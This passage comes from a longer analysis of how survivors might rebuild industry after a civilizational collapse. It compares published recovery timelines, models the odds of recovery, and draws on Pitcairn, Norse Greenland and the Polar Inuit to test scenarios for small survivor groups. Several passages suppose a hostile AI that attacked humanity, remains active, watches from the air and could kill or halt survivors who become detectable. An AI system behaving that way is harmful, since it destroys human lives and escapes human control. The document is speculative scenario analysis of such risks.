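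Solar panels would come late, at the same stage as electronics. They need silicon almost as pure as that in computer chips, so only a society with advanced industry could make them.

Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* reports Dartnell's overall answer as "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult". He thinks a society could use wood for heat and renewable electricity for everything else if its population stayed small enough, preferably in a place with both forests and fast rivers, such as Scandinavia or Canada. The woodland sums above suggest that he is right about the limit on population but a little too pessimistic about getting started. A society of half a million could have iron, electric motors and railways on wood and water power alone, but one of 50 million probably couldn't unless it found coal or got much better at growing trees.

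### How long each step might take

Rodriguez treats the arrival of industry as a matter of waiting for the right conditions. If they turn up on average once every τ years, the chance of having industry within t years of farming is

1 − e^(−t/τ).

Her best guess for τ is 10,000 years, which gives a 5 per cent chance of industrialising within about 500 years and a 95 per cent chance within 30,000. Her pessimistic value, 90,000 years, assumes that Britain industrialised earlier than it would have in nine out of ten possible histories. The formula treats the chance as the same every year, so a village that has just begun farming is as likely to industrialise in the next year as Georgian England was, and the formula therefore overestimates the chance of a very short wait.

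She then estimates how much faster survivors would go because of what the old world left them. A number below 1 means slower.

| What would be different | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer natural resources, but leftover equipment | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 | 2 |
| A healthier, faster-growing population | 1.1 | 3 |
| Institutions and values | 5 | 10 |
| Dislike of technology | 0.9 | 1 |
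| All multiplied together | 2.7 | 90 |

Dividing 10,000 years by these totals gives her best guess of 100 to 3,700 years, and dividing 90,000 gives 1,000 to 33,000.

Nearly all the certainty of a speed-up comes from the row for institutions and values, such as property rights, honest government and respect for scientific method. Rodriguez calls this view very speculative. Without that row, the totals run from 0.5 to 9, and her best guess becomes roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. People who had just lived through famine and an attack by machines might not keep honest courts for long. But 1.1 to 2 seems very low for surviving knowledge, since her argument relies so heavily on books. These two errors may partly cancel out.

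She gives little weight to the possibility that survivors would turn against technology, because this would prevent recovery only if every group rejected it for centuries. After an AI catastrophe, survivors might ban only computers, which would let them rebuild industry but not advance beyond it.

Some of her readers thought recovery would be much faster than she estimated. One guessed it would take about 200 years to get from foraging to industry, half to reach something like ancient Athens and half to copy the machines left behind. Another expected that in most cases survivors would be back to technology from well into the twentieth century within ten years. A third called that incredibly optimistic, since the cheap fuel and the most accessible phosphate rock were gone. Ten years seems right only for a region that never really collapsed.

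Jehn's estimates look quite different.

| Step | Rodriguez | Jehn |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging to farming | Years, if the climate is suitable | About 2,000 years, or 500 after a partial setback |
| Farming to pre-industrial crafts and trade | Included in the row below | About 2,500 years |
| Pre-industrial crafts and trade to industry | 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 if Britain was lucky (both counted from farming) | About 500 years |
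| Whole path | Nearly the same as the row above | About 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500 |

Jehn and Rodriguez are measuring different things. Jehn asks how long each step took in societies that completed it, under good conditions. His 500 years run from around 1500, when the share of workers in farming started to fall, to today's richest countries. They leave out the centuries that Rome and China spent at a pre-industrial level without going further. Rodriguez's 10,000 years include such periods. This is also why Jehn's range is much narrower. He says that he is ambivalent about the odds, and that anything beyond the pre-industrial level is quite uncertain.

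Rodriguez then shortens the estimated time to account for everything survivors would inherit, while Jehn hardly adjusts for it. Jehn mentions that China cut its farm workforce from about 80 to 25 per cent in only 50 years by using technology from countries that had already industrialised, but he assumes that nobody would be left to give survivors such help. If Australia or New Zealand kept its industry, it could provide that help. A farming country that could bring in machines and teachers might then need closer to 50 years than 500.

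A few centuries to a couple of thousand years seems the most reasonable range for how long literate farmers would take to rebuild industry without outside help. Jehn's estimate of 5,000 years fits people who have forgotten nearly everything.

### The path as a chain of stages

In 2020 MichaelA proposed a more systematic approach in *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse*. A researcher would define several kinds of collapse and recovery, estimate the chance of getting from one to the other, and see which estimates mattered most. Michael Wiebe doubted that this was worth much beyond a toy model, arguing that the assumptions would almost entirely determine the results and that the uncertainty would be massive. MichaelA took a job on nuclear risk and never did the project. Another forum user, Arepo, later built calculators for a similar project, and described them as a way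 to ask the question rather than answer it.

Arepo's calculators use a Markov chain, in which a civilization is in one of several states and has a fixed chance of moving from each state to any other. Unlike a simple sum of Jehn's three steps, the calculators can include a civilization falling back to an earlier state, and they can make each recovery harder than the last. Rodriguez thinks there are enough resources for one recovery, or perhaps a few, but is much less confident that there are enough for many.

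A chain with only one step shows both the use of this method and the force of Wiebe's objection. Suppose a farming society has a yearly chance u of reaching industry and a yearly chance d of meeting something that ends its prospects for good. Its chance of ever reaching industry is

u / (u + d).

If u is 1 in 10,000 and the only danger is natural extinction, which Rodriguez puts at 1 in 870,000 a year, the chance of recovery is 99 per cent. She reports the same figure for a world in which survivors quickly recover farming but industry takes as long as it did the first time. With her faster timelines, she puts the chance between 97 and 99.99 per cent.

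If an AI were still running and had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of noticing the society and permanently stopping its progress, the chance of reaching industry would fall to 9 per cent. Nobody knows whether 1 in 1,000 is even roughly right, so 9 per cent is not a reliable estimate, but the drop shows that Rodriguez's very high odds depend on nature being the only danger. If people reached industry ten times faster, the chance would rise to 50 per cent, unless building faster also made them easier to notice.

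### After 100 and 1,000 years

The table gives the highest level each group could plausibly reach. These are inferences from the evidence above, not published estimates. They assume that the AI has stopped working or gone away, that the climate allows farming, and that the group survives its first few years.

| Starting point | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated band of foragers or gardeners | Foraging or simple farming, with scrap-metal tools | Farming, or crafts and trade if it joins a larger population |
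| Farming districts with millions of people in contact | Pre-industrial crafts and trade, with some electricity | Industry |
| Refuge of 100 to 1,000 people, alone | Farming, with a few crafts | Pre-industrial crafts and trade; industry only with rapid growth |
| Scattered urban remnants, tens of thousands worldwide | Farming and salvage | Pre-industrial crafts and trade; industry if the groups merge and grow |
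| Island state with several million people | Industry, with little or no new electronics | Electronics |

The entries for a refuge depend almost entirely on population growth. At 1 per cent a year, a thousand people would become 21 million after a thousand years. If disasters halved their numbers once a century, there would be only about 20,000, which is too few for industry however good their library was.

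The farming districts are the hardest to judge. They would have the people, the food and probably the wood to industrialize, and a thousand years is well within Rodriguez's best guess. But Song China had all of these, with far more people, and did not industrialize. The case for expecting industry depends on survivors knowing that it is possible and wanting it enough to keep feeding the people working on it.

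An island state could lose its place in the table if its machines wore out faster than it learned to replace them. Its best protection might be to teach people in the farming districts overseas, who could become the suppliers, customers and engineers that making electronics would require.

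## What small isolated communities show about mixes of survivors

Most of the groups in that table could rebuild more if they were able to join another group. No past community was quite like any of these groups, but several had to rely for decades on whatever mix of people and skills they started with.

### Pitcairn

In January 1790, mutineers from the British naval ship Bounty landed on Pitcairn, an uninhabited Pacific island of 4.5 square kilometres, and burned their ship. *The historical archaeology of settlement at Pitcairn Island 1790-1856* (Erskine, 2004) lists 28 settlers: nine British seamen, six Polynesian men, twelve Polynesian women and a baby girl.

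They had a useful mix of skills and supplies. The seamen brought saws, axes, a forge, muskets, pigs, goats and chickens. The women knew how to make cloth from bark and how to grow and cook taro and breadfruit, which earlier Polynesians had left growing there. Their houses combined European plank walls with Polynesian thatch.

The settlers were in more danger from each other than from hunger. The seamen divided the land among themselves and gave the Polynesian men none. When one seaman's partner died, they took a woman from a Polynesian man to replace her. The man plotted a revolt, and in 1791 he and another Polynesian man were killed for it. In 1793 the other four Polynesian men killed five of the seamen, and soon all four were dead too. One of the surviving seamen later killed himself, two others murdered a third, and one of the murderers died of asthma in 1800. That left John Adams as the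 only man on the island, with the women and children.

The population then grew quickly, to 66 in 1825 and 194 in 1856. Measured from the original 28, growth averaged about 3 per cent a year in spite of the killings. According to Whalesite's *Pitcairn Island*, the Polynesian men and three of the seamen left no children, so only six of the founding men have descendants. Even if all twelve women had children, the effective population size of the founders was only 16. Like the Ashkenazi example, Pitcairn suggests that a population can survive a very small beginning if it doesn't stay small.

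Some skills survived less well than the population did. The women kept making bark cloth for decades, but Erskine thinks the settlement may soon have lost skills in areas such as blacksmithing and canoe-building. The women tried to leave in 1794, but the boat built for the purpose capsized at its launch. Adams could barely write, and the children had no proper schoolmaster until an English sailor, John Buffett, joined them in 1823.

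No ship visited until 1808, and its captain stayed for six hours. Regular visits began in 1821. Contact brought trade, teachers and disease. In 1831 the British government moved everyone to Tahiti, where 17 died within the year, mostly of fever. The Pitcairn Islands Study Center's *Census Data* lists 70 people back on the island afterwards, so about a fifth of those who left had died. That is close to the median death rate in the Amazonian epidemics described earlier.

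The Polynesians who lived on Pitcairn before the Bounty settlers had all the right skills, but their settlement still failed. Erskine describes evidence that they traded with Henderson and Mangareva until about 1500. Mangareva's people then seem to have ruined their land and fought over food. The trade stopped, and people eventually abandoned both Pitcairn and Henderson. The Bounty settlers never had to survive alone for that long. By 1856 they too were leaving, on British ships, for the larger Norfolk Island.

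### Norse Greenland

The Norse settlement of Greenland began with far more people than Pitcairn's, but it did not last. Settlers from Iceland started farming in the south-west in about 985, and at their peak they probably numbered 2,000 to 3,000. They had cattle, sheep, iron tools, stone churches and a bishop, and some of them could read and write. The smaller Western Settlement emptied in the fourteenth century. The last written record from the Eastern Settlement concerns a wedding in 1408, and its farms seem to have been empty by about 1450.

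The Norse knew how to work iron, but Greenland had too little wood to smelt much of it or to build many large ships. They depended on Europe for metal and timber, and paid largely in walrus tusks. In 2020 the archaeologist James Barrett and his colleagues found that the tusks reaching Europe came from smaller animals and from farther north over time, which suggests that hunters had used up the nearer herds. By then Europeans could also buy more elephant ivory. The Black Death reached Norway in 1349 and killed a large part of its population, and fewer ships came to Greenland afterwards.

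The farms were in trouble too. In 2022 Boyang Zhao and colleagues examined mud from a lake near Norse farms and found that the climate had dried steadily during the settlement but cooled little, although cold had been the usual explanation. Dry summers would have meant less hay, which the cattle needed in large amounts to get through a long winter indoors. A 2023 study led by Marisa Borreggine estimated that the sea had risen by as much as three metres in places, which would have flooded some of the best pasture. None of these explanations rules out the others, and a community with good trade might have survived a few bad decades of farming.

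It is only partly fair to say, as Jared Diamond has, that the Norse in Greenland failed largely because they clung to European ways and wouldn't learn from the Inuit, who stayed on after them. Chemical evidence from Norse skeletons suggests that seafood, mainly seal, rose from about 20 per cent of the diet to as much as 80 per cent, a very large change for cattle farmers. But archaeologists have found no good evidence that the Norse took up kayaks or Inuit harpoons. They seem to have relied on seals that migrated past in spring, so they would have gone hungry if the seals didn't arrive.

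Inuit hunters could also catch seals in midwinter, through holes in the ice. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes how hard this was in the central Canadian Arctic. A hunter had to find a breathing hole under the snow, smell it to check that a seal still used it, feel out its shape with a curved piece of antler, and then stand still in the dark, sometimes for hours, before making one thrust. Outsiders can learn such skills if somebody teaches them. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters from 1903 on King William Island, where Franklin's men had starved, and survived because he sought out the local Netsilik and learned from them. Nobody knows whether the Norse were on good enough terms with their neighbours to do the same.

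It's also unclear how many of the Norse died in Greenland and how many left. Many archaeologists now think people probably left gradually, and that most of those who left were young adults. A community of 2,000 that lost 20 more people a year than it gained would be empty within a century, without any single disaster. The couple who married in 1408 later lived in Iceland, but survivors of a worldwide collapse might have no other community to move to.

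### The Polar Inuit

Farther north, in the region now called Avanersuaq, the Polar Inuit, or Inughuit, no longer had kayaks, bows and arrows, or leisters (three-pronged fish spears) in the 1850s. Without bows they couldn't hunt caribou, and without leisters they caught few of the char in their streams. Harper writes in *Taissumani, July 10* that without boats they had to stay on land all summer, living on food they had stored in spring, and that their population was falling.

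Boyd, Richerson and Henrich attribute the loss to an epidemic in the 1820s. It killed the older people who knew how to make these things, and custom required the living to bury the dead with their possessions, so there were no kayaks left to copy. The survivors remembered kayaks but couldn't make one. If they are right, this loss was much more sudden than the one Henrich proposed for Tasmania.

The date is doubtful, though. LeMoine and Darwent (2016), in *Development of Polar Inughuit Culture in the Smith Sound Region*, say the Inughuit had already lost kayaks and bows when Europeans first met them in 1818. They think epidemics were one of many causes of change in Inughuit life, along with the colder climate of the Little Ice Age. Kayaks may have been little use while ice covered the sea for most of the year, so people could have stopped building them long before anyone needed them again.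 The epidemic probably contributed to the loss, but this case doesn't cleanly isolate its effect.

The recovery is better documented. In about 1859 the shaman Qitdlarssuaq, fleeing revenge for a murder, left Devon Island in Arctic Canada with 50 or 60 followers. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Qitdlarssuaq* reports that at least 24 of them turned back. The rest, perhaps 30 people, reached Greenland in about 1863. Explorersweb's *An Inuit Shaman and a Great Migration that Ended in Murder* says that several died there when a fire they lit in an American explorer's empty cabin set off his explosives. People salvaging in a ruined industrial city could easily make similar mistakes.

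Only about 140 Polar Inuit were left by then. The migrants taught them to make kayaks, bows and leisters again, and married into their families. Kayaks built there around 1900 were broad like those of Baffin Island, rather than slim like those of West Greenland, which suggests that the Polar Inuit relearned the craft from the migrants. *Living on the Edge* (LeMoine, Kaplan and Darwent, 2016) reports that about 38 per cent of the population could trace some ancestry to the migrants a century later.

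British and American ships had been visiting since 1818, bringing wood, iron and guns, but their crews couldn't teach anyone to build a kayak. Thirty migrants with the right skills helped more than all those ships had. But the migrants couldn't survive everywhere, even with their skills. In 1873 Qitdlarssuaq and about 21 others started for home. He died on the way, the hunting failed, and after starvation, murder and cannibalism only five people returned to Greenland.

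### What the three cases cannot prove

Population size alone would have predicted these outcomes badly. A founding group of 28 grew sevenfold, a community of about 140 was declining until 30 more people arrived, and a community of more than 2,000 disappeared. Contact with outsiders would have predicted them better, since the Norse declined as ships stopped coming and the other two communities did well after visitors arrived. But it would be easy to pick three other cases with the opposite pattern, since contact brought mostly death to many peoples.

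Like the founders of Polynesia, these communities are a sample biased towards survivors. The Bounty settlers are well known because they had descendants, naval visitors and a scandal. If all 28 had died in 1793, the next ship might have found some graves and a rusty forge, and nobody would use Pitcairn as an example. Erskine cites about 25 Pacific islands that people settled and later abandoned, and for most of them little evidence shows whether the settlers starved, fought or sailed away.

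None of the three communities had the ruins of an industrial world to live on, or an enemy that could search from the air. They are better evidence of how people get along and pass skills to one another than of the level of technology survivors could reach.

### Five hundred technicians join 20,000 farmers

Suppose the AI has stopped working, and 500 technicians come out of a shelter and reach a district where 20,000 subsistence farmers are still growing food. Every figure in the table is assumed.

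| Assumption | Figure |
|---|---|
| Technicians | 500 adults, half of them women, aged 40 on average, with 25 working years left |
| Their trades | 100, with five people in each |
| Food they bring | One year's supply |
| Farmers able to work | 60 per cent, or 12,000 |
| Food grown beyond the farmers' own needs | 5 per cent in a normal year |
| Apprenticeships | Five years, with a third of apprentices dying or giving up |
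| Chance that the technicians bring a serious disease | 20 per cent, or 2 per cent after six weeks' quarantine |
| Deaths if they do | 10 per cent of the farmers |
| Deaths prevented by clean water, midwifery and simple medicine | 5 per 1,000 people a year |

In a normal year the 12,000 workers grow enough for 21,000 people, or 1.75 each. After feeding themselves and the technicians, they have enough food left for another 500 people. About 285 workers could therefore leave the fields to become apprentices (500/1.75). Over 25 years, five groups of that size would total 1,425 apprentices, of whom 950 would finish. That is nine or ten people in each trade, nearly twice as many as at the start.

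Most of them couldn't practise full time. Once the original technicians had died, the district could spare about 570 workers from farming, including new apprentices, so the rest would have to practise their trades in winter and farm in summer. If better seed, ploughs and grain stores had raised the surplus to 10 per cent by then (also assumed), about 1,090 could be spared. The technicians might therefore be most useful early on if they improved grain stores before working on the turbine.

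With the apprentices out of the fields, a harvest 10 per cent below normal (assumed) would feed 18,450 people. If the technicians lived on a year's food they had saved, the farmers would have to eat about 8 per cent less than usual. If the technicians took their usual share of the harvest and kept their store locked, the farmers would have to eat 10 per cent less. The difference in calories is small, but it would probably seem larger to hungry farmers with a locked storehouse in the middle of their district.

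Infection could do more harm than any of this. Without quarantine, the assumed 20 per cent chance of an outbreak that kills 10 per cent of 20,000 people gives an average of 400 deaths. Six weeks of quarantine would cut that average to 40. The technicians' medicine and clean water would save about 100 lives a year, enough to offset the average deaths in four years without quarantine or about five months with it. But an actual outbreak would kill 2,000 people and take 20 years to offset, if the farmers let the technicians stay. The death rate could be much higher among people meeting outsiders for the first time.

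The technicians and farmers might fight over the same things as the settlers on Pitcairn. A group that arrived with guns, claimed the best land and kept the farmers out of its decisions would be repeating the seamen's mistakes, and a mostly male submarine crew might also fight over women, as the seamen did. Suppose the chance of a violent break is 2 per cent a year if the technicians live apart and guard their stores, and 0.5 per cent if they marry local people and share control of the food. The arrangement would then have a 60 per cent chance of lasting through the 25 years of training in the first case and 88 per cent in the second. Over 50 years, the chances would be 36 and 78 per cent.

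If things went well and the population grew by an assumed 1 per cent a year, it would reach about 34,000 after two generations. These people could have forges, clinics, schools and a few small hydroelectric plants, but they would still be well short of the 67,000 in the earlier rough calculation for early industry.

### The same technicians alone

If the same 500 people found nobody, they would have to become farmers themselves. They would at least have the coordination that Beckstead values in a refuge. They would need about 150 hectares of grain land, five times as much as the group of 100 described earlier, or 300 hectares if beginners got only half the yield (assumed). Digging 300 hectares at the same rate would take 400 people (assumed) 50 days. They would have enough stored food for only one attempt.

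If the first harvest succeeds and an assumed 80 per cent of them keep farming, only 100 people are free for other work, one for each trade, compared with 500 technicians and 285 apprentices in the joint settlement. They also have nobody to teach until their own children are old enough.

At an average age of 40, most of the women would have few childbearing years left. Assuming 100 of them each raised three children, the next generation would have 300 adults. If 80 per cent of them farmed, 60 would be left to practise 100 trades, so at least 40 trades would disappear as the original technicians died, unless people combined trades. With the same family size, the 300 might raise 450 children. The population would be growing again by the end of the second generation, but people would have to relearn the lost trades from books.

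Age changes this result more than expertise does. If the technicians were 25 on average, and we assume that each of the 250 women raised four children, the next generation would have 1,000 adults, with two people available for each trade. Occupants chosen for their experience would tend to be older and have less time to teach what they know.

Isolation would protect the 500 survivors from outside diseases and leave them no neighbours to fight, but they could still fight each other, as the 28 Bounty settlers did. A quarrel that split the 500 in half could separate the only two groups whose trades depended on each other.

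### Staying apart and meeting

Even a little contact between groups can give survivors some of the benefits of more. In 1996 the biologists Scott Mills and Fred Allendorf proposed that one to ten migrants per generation are usually enough to keep separate animal populations from losing too much genetic variety. Occasional visits could therefore provide marriage partners. Learning skills takes longer contact but not many people, as the Polar Inuit found. However, even a little contact can be dangerous, because one infected visitor can start an epidemic.

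The timing of contact matters as much as the amount. If we assume that the danger of infection halves each year after a plague and that 2 per cent of the experts die each year, waiting three years removes seven-eighths of the danger and loses only about 6 per cent of the experts. Waiting 20 years loses a third of them, and the danger from that plague barely falls after about the tenth year. A few years apart, followed by quarantine and then regular visits, therefore looks much better than immediate contact or permanent isolation. But technicians with a year's food couldn't wait three years unless they could already farm, and people who stayed apart for decades might have little immunity to diseases that kept circulating elsewhere.

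An AI that is still looking for people changes the calculation, because the danger may not fade with time. Farmers who own only hoes may be a low priority for it until technicians move in with a radio transmitter and electric lights. On the assumed figures, and ignoring population growth, the technicians would save about 5,000 lives over 50 years. If there were more than a 25 per cent chance that their presence would lead the AI to kill all 20,000 farmers, the farmers would be better off without them. The farmers might reasonably set a much lower limit, since an attack would also leave them no descendants.

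The technicians could reduce this danger by first teaching midwifery, water treatment and seed selection, which would hardly change how the district looked from the air. Dams, transmitters and lit workshops would be easier to detect, so they could wait until the survivors had better reason to think that nothing was watching.
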